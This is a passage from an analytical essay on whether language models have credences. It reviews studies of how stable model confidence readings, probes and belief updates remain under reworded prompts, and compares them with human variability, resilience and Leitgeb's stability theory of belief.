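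The most serious problem with the comparison is that these experiments mostly repeat the question in the same words. Sundh and colleagues measured the human equivalent of a model's run-to-run variation, not of its spread across equivalent wordings. Kolvoort and colleagues came closer by changing the subject matter and sometimes asking about absence instead of presence, but they didn't paraphrase a question about a single proposition. People's answers would presumably vary more if the wording changed as well. If ordinary noise had a standard deviation of 0.10 and rewording independently added another 0.10, the total would be about 0.14. Measuring the actual effect would require giving people and models the same set of paraphrases, spaced far enough apart for the people to forget their earlier answers.

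Variation on repetition is also easier to excuse than variation between wordings. If people judge from a handful of cases, their answers vary because they didn't take the time to think of more, and each answer is still a reasonable estimate from the cases that came to mind. This excuse is harder to make for a model that always answers 0.70 to one wording and 0.81 to another. The wording might, however, influence which cases come to mind, in people as well as in models. Repeating the question in the same words would then keep bringing up the same kind of cases, and the answers could agree closely while all being off in the same direction.

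## How far model confidence moves under equivalent wordings

The experiments on people mostly repeated a question in the same words. Language model researchers have changed the wording and found average spreads in confidence from about 0.01 to more than 0.10. Much of this range depends on whether they reworded the instruction to answer, the request for a confidence value, or the question.

### Rewording the instruction to answer

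Xia and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, testing eleven models with ten ways of measuring confidence. The models included GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. They answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets, including SciQ (science) and PopQA (people, places and works, many of them obscure). Only the instruction before each question changed, in ten versions such as "Answer the question with minimal words" and "Provide an answer for the question without explanation". The models always chose the most probable token, so their answers involved no random sampling.

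To measure stated confidence, Xia and colleagues have a model answer a question, then use a second prompt to get its probability that the answer is correct. P(True), a measure based on token probabilities, is the normalized probability that the model calls its own answer "True" when shown the question and that answer. They also trained probes, including SAPLMA, which predicts whether an answer is correct from the activations at its last token.

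The robustness score is one minus the spread, measured as the average standard deviation. On SciQ, stated confidence scored 0.99, P(True) 0.95 and SAPLMA 0.89, so their spreads were about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.11. Spreads on the other three datasets were similar, at 0.01 to 0.02 for stated confidence, 0.05 to 0.07 for P(True), and 0.08 to 0.14 for SAPLMA. The invented river replies have a spread of 0.06, which is fairly typical of P(True) but much larger than the spread for stated confidence in this test.

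Whether these methods count as robust depends on the tolerance ε, the largest gap the definition allows between readings from two equivalent prompts. Readings within an interval of length ε have a standard deviation of at most ε/2, which occurs when half of them are at each end. A robust method must therefore score at least 1 − ε/2. With ε = 0.1 the score must be at least 0.95, so on SciQ stated confidence passes, P(True) is borderline, and SAPLMA fails. All three pass with ε = 0.25, and none passes with ε = 0.01. Since nothing fixes ε, we can use the results to rank the methods by steadiness but not to decide which are steady enough.

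A very high score doesn't guarantee that a method is robust, because the score is an average over questions. A method scores 0.99 if its readings for every question have a standard deviation of 0.01. It also scores 0.99 if its readings don't vary for 98% of questions and split evenly between 0 and 1 for the other 2%. Such splits do occur. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, Mistral Large (123 billion parameters) gave the same answer after all ten instructions, but stated a confidence of 1.00 after five of them and 0.00 after the other five. Qwen2.5-14B stated 0.95 all ten times for its answer that oxidation occurs at the anode, but its P(True) for that answer was 1.00 five times and 0.00 five times. It would be very strange to attribute a credence of 0.5 to either model just because these split readings average 0.5.

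Xia and colleagues compared confidence only between equivalent answers, so their scores also exclude every wording that made a model answer differently than it did under the default instruction. On average they kept 86% of the ten wordings for SciQ but only 64% for PopQA. The default is always kept, so on PopQA about 40% of the other nine wordings changed the answer. Excluding these cases is reasonable when testing a confidence method, because confidence in one answer need not equal confidence in another. But a credence attaches to a proposition, such as that a certain book is by a certain author. A model that stops giving this answer has quite possibly become less confident of it, and the reported spreads don't include any such drop.

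### Rewording the request for confidence

The first test was unlikely to move stated confidence much, because once a model has given the same answer, the prompt that asks for its confidence is nearly the same whatever the earlier instruction was. Xia and colleagues suggest this explanation, and they ran a second test in which they reworded only the request for confidence. The average spread of stated confidence rose from 0.014 to 0.087, with 0.072 on SciQ and 0.105 on PopQA. This test is closer to the river example, where the five prompts also asked for the same probability in different words.

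The seven requests in the second test differed in answer format as well as wording. Some asked for a number from 0 to 1, others for a percentage or a number from 0 to 10, and some replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". Two offered thirteen phrases to choose from. Xia and colleagues converted the phrases into numbers, with "Almost certain" as 0.95 and both "Likely" and "Probably" as 0.7. A model that replies 1.00 in figures and "Almost certain" in words appears to have changed its confidence by 0.05, though it picked the highest option both times. Answers to the numerical requests tended to be closer to one another than to answers to the verbal ones, so the spread among purely numerical requests is probably below 0.087.

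A fixed conversion table also poorly matches how models use such phrases. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated the confidence behind phrases such as "I think" from how often a model's repeated answers contradicted the sentence containing the phrase. They then used each phrase's average to predict the confidence behind new sentences. Across their 13 models, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 within the same task and by 0.12 to 0.29 on a different task. So "probably" can reflect quite different levels of confidence in a history question and a mathematics problem.

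In a smaller study without verbal labels, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions and discarded one with a disputed answer. They kept each model's 99 remaining answers fixed and asked for the probability that each was correct. Then they asked again in two equivalent ways, once for the probability on a scale from 0 to 100 and once for the probability that the answer was incorrect, which they subtracted from one.

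| Model | New request | Mean shift | Answers that shifted by at least 0.2 | Answers that crossed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | scale from 0 to 100 | 0.084 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | probability of being incorrect | 0.043 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | scale from 0 to 100 | 0.053 | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | probability of being incorrect | 0.066 | 7.1% | 6.1% |

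These shifts would correspond to spreads of roughly 0.04 to 0.07 if the readings were normally distributed, but the shifts were far from normal. A normal distribution with a mean shift of 0.043 would put about one answer in 5,000 beyond 0.2, whereas 4 of DeepSeek's 99 answers shifted that far. Most answers must have moved very little while a few moved a lot, as in the titanium example.

For attributing credences, the few large shifts matter more than the mean shift. If we say that a model has a credence of about 0.9 in each of its answers, a typical shift of 0.05 is no reason to withdraw the claim. A shift from 0.9 to 0.6 is a good reason to withdraw it for that answer, but is little evidence about the others. Such data suggest that attributions are safe for most of the propositions tested and unsafe for some, but we can't identify the unsafe ones from one reading per proposition. Testing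 a second wording would expose many of them.

Ninety-nine answers are too few to estimate precisely how often large shifts occur. If 4 of 99 shift by at least 0.2, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%, so the differences between the rows of the table may be due to chance. DeepSeek ran at temperature zero, but Anthropic's interface didn't accept a temperature setting, so some of Sonnet's shifts may be run-to-run variation. Meyer and colleagues could have measured this variation by repeating the original prompt unchanged, but they didn't.

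### Steady readings that ignore the answer

On this evidence, stated confidence looks fairly steady, at least on average. To show why that isn't enough, Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions with difficulties spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a question of difficulty d, each of ten answers is correct with probability 1 − d. They considered a method that assigns a confidence of 1 − d to every answer to a question, even if one answer is "Paris" and another is "Rome".

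This method does well by the usual measures, but it gives no information about which of two answers to the same question is right. Its calibration error is 0.01, and its AUROC is 0.83, where guessing gives 0.50. This means that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher value than a randomly chosen incorrect one 83% of the time, which happens because correct answers mostly come from easier questions. The value also stays exactly the same when an answer is reworded.

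Such a reading could still correspond to a credence, but in a different proposition. Someone who hears a question about medieval Norway may think "I'll probably get this wrong" before any answer comes to mind. She then has a low credence that she will answer correctly, and we would misdescribe her if we treated that as a measurement of her credence that Haakon was king.

Xia and colleagues therefore measure sensitivity as well. They sample ten answers to a question at a temperature of 0.7, group them by meaning, and compare the largest group with the smallest:

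sensitivity = average of |gap between the groups − gap within the largest group|,

where each gap is the mean difference between pairs of readings and the average runs over all questions. A method that always gave 1 to correct and 0 to incorrect answers would reach a sensitivity of 1 in the simulation. The method that returns 1 − d has a sensitivity of 0. The table compares the sensitivity of some actual readings with their spread across the ten instructions.

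| Reading | Spread, SciQ | Sensitivity, SciQ | Spread, PopQA | Sensitivity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| P(True) | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| The same probability, rescaled | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Probe at the end of the answer (SAPLMA) | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
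| Separate classifier that sees only the text | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Stated confidence barely changed when the answer did. On PopQA, the models must usually have stated a high confidence, because most answers were wrong and the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.61. A model that has no idea might reasonably give 0.2 to each of two incompatible answers, but it can't reasonably give 0.8 to both. Whether the two answers differed in correctness also made little difference to stated confidence, whose sensitivity was 0.084 when both were right or both wrong and 0.089 when only one was right. For P(True), the figures were 0.231 and 0.347.

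Noise can raise the sensitivity score because the score uses the absolute value of a difference, so random ups and downs don't cancel. In the simulation, a method that returned 0 or 1 at random, with 1 more likely for easier questions, reached a sensitivity of 0.18, the same as P(True) on SciQ. But the random method had an average standard deviation of 0.28 between equivalent answers, compared with 0.03 for P(True). Noise therefore can't explain much of P(True)'s sensitivity, though it may explain a good part of SAPLMA's. The score also doesn't measure whether confidence moves in the right direction. When asked which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, Llama-70B received a perfect sensitivity score for stating a confidence of 1.00 in "Convex" and 0.00 in the correct answer, "Concave".

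Across models and methods, steadier confidence readings tended to be less sensitive. The rank correlation between sensitivity and steadiness was −0.47 under rewording and −0.80 across equivalent answers. One reason is scale, since compressing the range of readings lowers both their spread and their sensitivity. Platt scaling, the rescaling in the table, passes the probability of the answer's tokens through a fitted S-shaped curve that keeps the order of the answers. On SciQ it cut the spread from 0.06 to 0.01 and the sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.04. The AUROC was 0.68 before and after, so the readings became steadier without getting better at separating right from wrong answers.

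We could do the same to any reading. If we replace each river reading c with 0.5 + 0.1 × (c − 0.5), the five replies lie between 0.516 and 0.531, and their spread falls from 0.06 to 0.006. A rule that a model has a credence only if its spread is below 0.05, or any other fixed number, is therefore useless by itself, because rescaling the readings can always bring the spread under the limit. The rule has to compare the spread with how far the reading moves when it should move.

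Stated confidence does badly by that comparison. Rewording the request for confidence had at least as large an effect as changing the answer on all four sets of questions, although the two effects were nearly equal on TriviaQA. On SciQ, rewording produced a spread of 0.072, which means an average gap of about 0.08 between two wordings if the readings are normally distributed. Changing the answer added only 0.03. These gaps are only roughly comparable, because converting phrases into numbers adds to the first and the second comes from sampled answers, but a credence should change much more with the answer than with the wording of the request.

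These results mostly describe open models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o's stated confidence had a sensitivity of 0.11, about twice the average, but also a larger spread across the ten instructions, 0.04. Overall, larger models had slightly higher sensitivity and slightly smaller spread, with many exceptions.

### Rewording the question itself

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded the questions themselves, which both studies above kept the same. They had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase factual and mathematical questions and removed paraphrases that shared too many words with the original. A language model then checked that each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a second program checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Thirteen models answered all versions without random sampling.

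Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points across wordings, but answers to individual questions changed a lot. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-1.7B had exactly the same accuracy on the original wordings as when each question was scored by its most frequent result across wordings. Yet these two results differed for 23% of the questions, with gains and losses cancelling out. Stronger models were more consistent. For GPT-4.1, the two results differed for 9% of the questions in TruthfulQA, 14% in SimpleQA (difficult factual questions) and 3% in GSM8K (school mathematics).

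Some of the changes may come from imperfect paraphrases. Human raters compared about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92 to 98% asked exactly the same thing. If 5% of paraphrases change the meaning slightly, about 23% of sets of five paraphrases contain at least one that does. But a change in meaning doesn't always change the answer, and Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not alter their conclusions.

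A model's answer can change when its confidence has barely moved, because a model that always picks its most probable answer has to pick one even when two are nearly tied. Suppose a model must answer yes or no, its credence in "yes" is 0.52, and rewording the question moves the measured credence with a standard deviation of 0.06. It will answer "no" to about 37% of wordings. With the same spread and a credence of 0.74, it will answer "no" to about one wording in 30,000. Its answers look far more stable in the second case, although its confidence moves just as much. Confidence can also move a lot without changing the answer, as when it drops from 0.95 to 0.55. Counts of changed answers therefore mainly measure how often a model is close to a tie. The hard questions in SimpleQA, of which GPT-4.1 answered only 38% correctly, should produce many near-ties.

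Changed answers would count much more strongly against attributing a credence to the model if it were highly confident each time. No single coherent credence can explain both replies if a model gives "Oslo, 95%" after one wording and "Bergen, 95%" after another. Faghih and colleagues didn't collect stated confidence alongside the answers, so we can't tell from their data how often this happens.

They interpret a correct answer to at least one wording as a sign that the model has the relevant knowledge but fails to retrieve it consistently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test to sort errors. It calls an error a semantic illusion if some equivalent prompt produces the correct answer, and a confabulation if none does and the model never admits to being unsure. It used 30 paraphrases of each question, and the classification was already fairly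 stable after about ten. This helps in deciding how many wordings to try, though checking whether a right answer ever appears is a coarser task than estimating the spread of a model's confidence.

Giving the right answer after at least one wording is too generous a test of credence. A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly after any one wording will do so at least once in ten wordings 65% of the time, but we would hardly say that it believed the right answer all along. In Kim and colleagues' data, for the median question with a recoverable error, one model answered correctly after only 17% of the paraphrases and another after 13%, or about four or five wordings out of 30. A low credence in the right answer describes this pattern better than hidden knowledge does.

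### A negative verdict on older models

*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, which appeared when GPT-4o was OpenAI's leading model, draws a much more sweeping conclusion. Pawitan and Holmes (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 on puzzles about causation, logic and statistics. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and to reconsider its answer, on the assumption that a confident model would not change it.

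The wording of the second request had a large effect on how often the models kept their answers. On the causal questions, Mistral kept 13% of its answers after "Please think again carefully", but 98% when it had first given a confidence score and the request explained that the researchers always ask for a double-check. GPT-4-turbo kept 39% in the first case and 65% in the second. The confidence scores barely varied. In a task with 250 logical arguments, both GPT models gave every answer a score of 100, though only 62% and 66% of their answers were right. Pawitan and Holmes conclude that the models of the time "do not have any internally coherent sense of confidence".

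The effect of the wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two requests aren't equivalent. People usually say "think again" when they have noticed a mistake, so the short request is some evidence that the answer is wrong. Adding that everyone gets a double-check removes most of that evidence. A model should therefore be more willing to change its answer after the short request. Mistral still changed its answers far too often. On the logical arguments it changed 98% of them, and its accuracy fell from 68% to 33%, well below chance.

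The constant scores are better evidence, but mainly against using the scores to measure confidence. A score of 100 for every answer is a real example of what Xia and colleagues simulated, a measure that is perfectly steady and completely uninformative. The models' behaviour contained more information than their reported scores. After the short request on the causal questions, GPT-4o kept 93% of the answers it had scored at least 95, and 77% of the others. So something in the model distinguished between its answers, even if crudely.

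Newer models can do much better. Meyer and colleagues found that when DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5 stated their confidence along with their answers, a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one about 95% of the time. The study used trivia questions, which are easier than logical puzzles, and the two models made only 17 errors between them, so the results aren't directly comparable to those for GPT-4o. But the GPT-4o results are no longer enough to support a general claim that language models lack any coherent confidence.

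### Whether internal readings are steadier

The results of Xia and colleagues don't suggest that readings from inside the model avoid the problem, at least for the probes they used. Such readings might avoid it if wording mainly affected how a model reports its confidence. SAPLMA had the largest spread of all ten readings on every set of questions. The probe at the end of the question was steadier, with a spread of 0.02 to 0.04, but it is read before the model answers, so it can't distinguish between answers. Two other internal readings, which summarize the model's activations or attention in a single number, had spreads of at most 0.02 but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.61.

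SAPLMA was the best of the ten readings at this task on three of the four sets, which makes its instability more troubling. But a probe can be unstable even if the model isn't. SAPLMA reads the activations at the last token of the answer, and a trivial change in phrasing can change which token is last. In the lens example, it gave "Concave lens" 0.07 and "Concave" 1.00. Llama-70B's confidence probably didn't change that much, and the probe was probably responding to the final token as well as to correctness.

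Other experiments differ on how robust probes are to rewording. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on the original answers to TruthfulQA reached an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to questions it hadn't seen, about 7% worse than without rewording. The rewording was mild, only adding a phrase such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" before the answer. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports much less robust results. The less its reworded statements resembled the models' training text, the less clearly the models' internal representations separated true from false. The two findings are compatible if probes are robust to small changes of phrasing but not large ones.

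AUROCs also don't measure how high the readings are, which is what we most need to know about a credence. If a new wording lowers every reading by 0.20, their order stays the same and so does the AUROC. A probe can therefore separate true statements from false ones equally well under two wordings and still give very different values for the same statement.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, reach the most favourable conclusion about internal readings. They trained linear probes on models' activations, including those of single attention heads, the small components that pass information between tokens. They applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief-like representations: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The probes for large models were highly accurate. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the model's behaviour,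 so the model seems to use what the probe reads. Training on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

Mendozza and Søgaard take these results to support the view that language models can have attitudes such as belief, at least on a simple functionalist theory. The evidence about use matters because neither SAPLMA's spread nor its AUROC shows whether the model relies on the information SAPLMA finds. But the models did least well on coherence, the standard that covers rewording, and a moderate result for coherence doesn't show whether an internal reading for a given proposition typically moves by 0.02 or by 0.20 when the wording changes. The claim that internal readings are steadier than reports is therefore still a conjecture, and the direct measurements so far mostly count against it.

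### What reliability these spreads imply

We can estimate the reliability of a reading from its spread if we assume how much the true credences differ. As before, we assume they have a standard deviation of either 0.30, as for a varied mixture of questions, or 0.08, as for questions about similar rivers. In the table, the spreads from Xia and colleagues are averages over their four sets of questions, and those from Meyer and colleagues are the rough conversions given above.

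| Reading and what changed | Spread | Reliability if true credences vary by 0.30 | Reliability if they vary by 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, instruction (Xia) | 0.014 | 0.998 | 0.97 |
| Stated confidence, request for confidence (Xia) | 0.087 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| P(True), instruction (Xia) | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| SAPLMA probe, instruction (Xia) | 0.115 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Confidence in a fixed answer, smallest shift (Meyer) | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
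| Confidence in a fixed answer, largest shift (Meyer) | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

For a varied mixture of questions, every confidence reading meets the usual research standard of 0.80 for reliability, and all but the probe exceed 0.90. Lin cites retest reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for a well-validated personality questionnaire. For similar questions, only stated confidence under a reworded instruction is clearly above 0.80, and rewording the instruction was the easy test. When people answer the same question again, their confidence has a spread of about 0.10, which would give reliabilities of 0.90 for the varied mixture and 0.39 for similar questions. By this measure, the models are at least about as reliable as people, except when confidence is read with the probe. The comparison favours people, though, because their spread came from identical wordings.

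These figures are probably too high, because they treat every question as having the average spread. The correct error variance is the average of the squared spreads, and a few large jumps raise it sharply. In the two earlier examples, the average spread is 0.01. If every question has a spread of 0.01, the error variance is 0.0001. If 2% of questions have a spread of 0.5 and the rest have none, it is 0.005, fifty times as large. With true credences that vary by 0.08, the reliability is 0.98 in the first case and 0.56 in the second. The results of Meyer and colleagues suggest that real models are somewhere in between, but neither study reports the average squared spread.

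We also don't know how much the credences really vary. If a model states a confidence between 0.90 and 1.00 for nearly everything, the differences between its true scores are much smaller than 0.30, and the last column of the table is more realistic. For the GPT models that stated 100 for every logical argument, the differences were zero, so reliability is undefined.

Researchers could avoid these assumptions by giving a model the same long list of propositions in two wordings and correlating the readings. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) did this for political attitudes. Across the 62 statements of a political questionnaire, each model's average responses to the official and reworded versions correlated at between 0.79 and 0.97. These are high values for psychological tests, but rewording the English version still moved four models'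 overall scores on the economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10, by between 0.9 and 2.5 points. A similar study of confidence would therefore have to report absolute agreement as well as correlations.

No study discussed here has measured how much a model's confidence in one fixed proposition varies when the question about it is reworded. Xia and colleagues and Meyer and colleagues asked how likely the model's own answer was to be correct, but kept the question constant. Faghih and colleagues and Kim and colleagues varied the question but recorded only answers. To measure this variation, researchers would need to give current models statements such as "The Danube is longer than the Dnieper" in at least ten equivalent wordings, with several runs of each where sampling can't be switched off. They would need to report the spread for every statement as well as the mean. They would also need to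 test negations and rival answers, to show whether the measured confidence depends on what the statement says.

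## Movement under evidence and movement under wording

A confidence reading can stay steady under rewording because it doesn't respond to anything. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports something close to this in models that answer questions about images. The models often gave up their first answer after a second message, but their mean stated confidence moved by no more than 0.079 in any condition. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Luna's adjusted rate of giving way was 61 points, yet its mean confidence rose by 0.033. As in the earlier Oslo and Bergen example, the stated number can stay steady while the credence changes a lot.

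A credence should move when evidence arrives, so we can judge a movement caused by wording only by comparing it with how far evidence moves the same reading. This comparison is difficult because the same evidence should move some credences much further than others.

### Equal credences with different resilience

Suppose you know that one coin is fair, while you have never tested another, which might be biased to any degree. Your credence that the next toss will land heads is 0.5 for both. Then each coin lands heads 12 times in 16 tosses. For the fair coin your credence should stay at 0.5. For the other, if you began by treating every degree of bias as equally likely, your credence after k heads in n tosses should be

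(k + 1) / (n + 2),

which is now 13/18, or 0.72. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used the term resilience for the property that distinguishes these credences. A resilient credence stays nearly the same when its holder learns more.

Most credences lie between these extremes. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare a coin that has landed heads once in two tosses with one that has landed heads 20 times in 40. The credence in heads is 0.5 for both coins, but one more head raises it to 0.60 for the first and only 0.51 for the second.

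Low resilience doesn't justify a change under rewording, because asking "How likely is heads?" adds no new toss to the evidence. But it might help explain the change. If a phrase happens to affect a model as much as one extra head, it will move the first credence by 0.10 and the second by 0.01. A wide spread across wordings could then be a sign that a credence rests on little evidence. Researchers could test this conjecture by checking whether the spread shrinks when the prompt includes more tosses.

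Li and colleagues measured resilience in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They described a coin's history either as a list of 64 outcomes or as the total numbers of heads and tails, and then added the same new outcomes to both. They define the weight of the earlier belief as

w = m × a / S,

where m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final estimate follows the old proportion of heads, and S is how strongly it follows the new one. For the ideal observer above, 16 new tosses give a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w is 64, the number of tosses already seen.

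For the models, 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 when presented as a list and between 9 and 151 when presented as totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Li and colleagues also chose lists and totals for which a model gave almost the same estimate before seeing new tosses. In four of the six models tested this way most closely, the same 16 new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the totals as after the list. In another, they moved it 2.5 times as far after the list as after the totals. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the counts, and 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 in either form.

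A model can give the same reading after two equivalent prompts and still respond differently to whatever comes next. Rewording experiments that only compare readings can't detect this. Even a line break can change how a model responds to new evidence. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 16 new outcomes and measured the probability it gave to heads as the next token. That probability followed the new outcomes with a slope of 0.36 when they were on a new line and 0.00 when they were on the same line as the old ones. The ideal observer's slope is 0.20 in both cases.

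Li and colleagues propose that the models don't store how much evidence supports an estimate, and instead recompute the estimate each time from the text in their context. This may well be true of estimates about coins described in a prompt. But a model's opinion about the Danube comes from its training, and the coin experiments don't show how resilient such opinions are.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

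Hannes Leitgeb uses a related idea to say when someone believes a proposition outright. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, contrast his theory with the simpler view that to believe P is to have a credence in P above some threshold t. Leitgeb requires the credence to stay above the threshold given anything that the person doesn't disbelieve:

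Pr(P | x) > t for every proposition x that the person does not disbelieve.

Suppose the threshold t is 0.7 and your credence that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper is 0.74. You have a credence of 0.40 that a certain atlas lists the Dnieper as longer. If you learn that it does, your credence that the Danube is longer should fall to 0.50, and if you learn that it doesn't, it should rise to 0.90. (These numbers are coherent, since 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.74.) You don't disbelieve the claim about the atlas, because your credence in its negation is 0.60, which is below the threshold. Given that claim, your credence that the Danube is longer would also fall below the threshold. On Leitgeb's theory, you therefore don't believe that the Danube is longer, even though your current credence is above the threshold.

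Nothing is wrong with your credence of 0.74, however. The theory limits which propositions you can believe outright, given your credences, but it hardly limits the credences themselves. Someone who believes only what they are certain of satisfies the condition whatever their other credences are, because learning something they thought possible can't lower a credence of 1. The theory also assumes there are credences to condition, so we can't use it to determine whether a language model has any.

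The theory doesn't mention wording either, because its conditions are propositions. We could extend it by letting x be a proposition such as "The question contains the words 'how likely'". An irrelevant wording should not change a credence at all, so it could never threaten a rational person's belief. The river replies would fail this extended test if t is 0.7, since two of them are 0.66 and 0.70, but they would all pass if t is 0.5. An outright belief can therefore survive even when the replies vary too much to tell whether the credence behind it is 0.74 or 0.78.

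### Measuring stability with probes

Dies and colleagues turn Leitgeb's condition into a score. The graded stability of a believed statement P is

γ(P) = (number of other non-disbelieved statements x with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of other non-disbelieved statements).

If 880 of 1,000 such statements leave P above the threshold, its stability is 0.88.

To estimate these probabilities, Dies and colleagues trained probes on the activations of 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. A probe labels each statement "true", "false" or "neither", where "neither" is for statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." A statement counts as believed if its most probable label is "true", and as non-disbelieved if that label is "true" or "neither". The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the believed statements, so it can be as low as one third.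 They estimated Pr(P | x) as the probability of "true" that a probe gives to a sentence of the form "Given x, P".

The median across models of each model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs and 0.74 for the meanings of words. The probability that the probe assigned to a statement alone predicted less than half of the variation in the statement's stability, with R² between 0.39 and 0.47. Statements with the same assigned probability can therefore differ considerably in stability.

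Dies and colleagues then tested whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired statements of nearly equal probability but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and challenged its answer three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, the model's probability for its first answer moved more on average, in either direction, for the less stable statements. But the differences were small, with medians between 0.011 and 0.026 in the three domains. Their 95% confidence intervals were entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one. The challenges came from a user who disagreed, so they combined social pressure with perhaps a little evidence.

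The probe-based scores are also limited because the probability of "true" for "Given x, P" is not quite a conditional probability. In the logic that Dies and colleagues adopt, such a sentence is neither true nor false when x is false, so doubt about x lowers the score for P. If P is certain and x has a 30% chance of being false, the sentence's probability of being true is at most 0.7, whereas the ordinary conditional probability is 1. A different estimator ranked the statements similarly but put most stabilities close to 1. The figure of 0.88 is therefore useful for comparing domains measured with the same method, but it doesn't measure the absolute stability of beliefs about cities.

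A probe can't show what would happen if the model learned x. It classifies one sentence about x and P, and the model may never use what the probe finds. Dies and colleagues treat their numbers as "representation-based estimates of epistemic support", not as direct observations of a unique set of credences. Their method also gives every conditional the same form, so it provides no evidence about the effect of rewording.

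*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can answer a factual question with perfect consistency, yet answer it differently under mild interference from the surrounding text. Repeating the question doesn't reveal this fragility, so an answer frequency of 100% may belong to a belief that a small change in context would overturn.

### Whether models move by the right amount

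By Bayes' rule, evidence should multiply the odds on a proposition by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the proposition is true than if it is false. The direction of a change is much easier to check than its size. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models' average confidence rose after supporting evidence, fell after refuting evidence, and moved little when the evidence was inconclusive.

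*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that models tend to react too weakly to news. In its illustration, a hint from OpenAI's chief executive about a major release might lead a forecaster to raise a probability from 55% to 70%, while the model raises it only to 60%. These changes imply a likelihood ratio of 1.9 for the forecaster and 1.2 for the model. Weak reactions make wording effects more serious. When Xia and colleagues reworded the request for confidence, the answers had a spread of 0.087, which corresponds to an average gap of about 0.10 between two wordings. That is twice the model's increase of 0.05 in the illustration.

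Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o satisfy assumptions of Bayesian epistemology by giving them evidence of differing quality along with each question. On the science questions in SciQ, GPT-3.5's average confidence was 0.851 with no evidence, 0.943 with a passage supporting the correct answer, and 0.714 with an irrelevant passage. The supporting passage raised confidence, as it should, but the irrelevant one lowered it by 0.137 when it should have had no effect. The drop might be partly reasonable, because people rarely supply a passage unless it bears on the question, so the absence of the expected answer could be some reason to doubt it. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model.

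*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models can't reliably compute even simple updates without reasoning first. It also reports that with reasoning, they mostly set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors are arithmetic mistakes. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues found that larger pre-trained models update more coherently than smaller ones. In *BayesBench* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues tested models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger ones accumulated evidence better over several turns, though this didn't reliably improve their predictions.

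Some departures from Bayes' rule are harmful. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' probabilities often became less accurate after they received extra information. But Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that departures can also help. They tested several methods of getting a model to take evidence into account and measured how far the resulting updates differed from Bayesian ones, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, and others produced updates that seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better results on tasks than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic pictures of the world are inaccurate.

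This result makes it harder to use Bayes' rule as a test for having credences. Suppose a model states a prior and a likelihood ratio, then gives a new probability that doesn't follow from them. It may have credences and update them badly, or it may have updated well from credences that differ from the numbers it stated. In the second case, the incoherence counts against the stated numbers as measurements of the credences, not against the credences themselves.

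### When the context keeps growing

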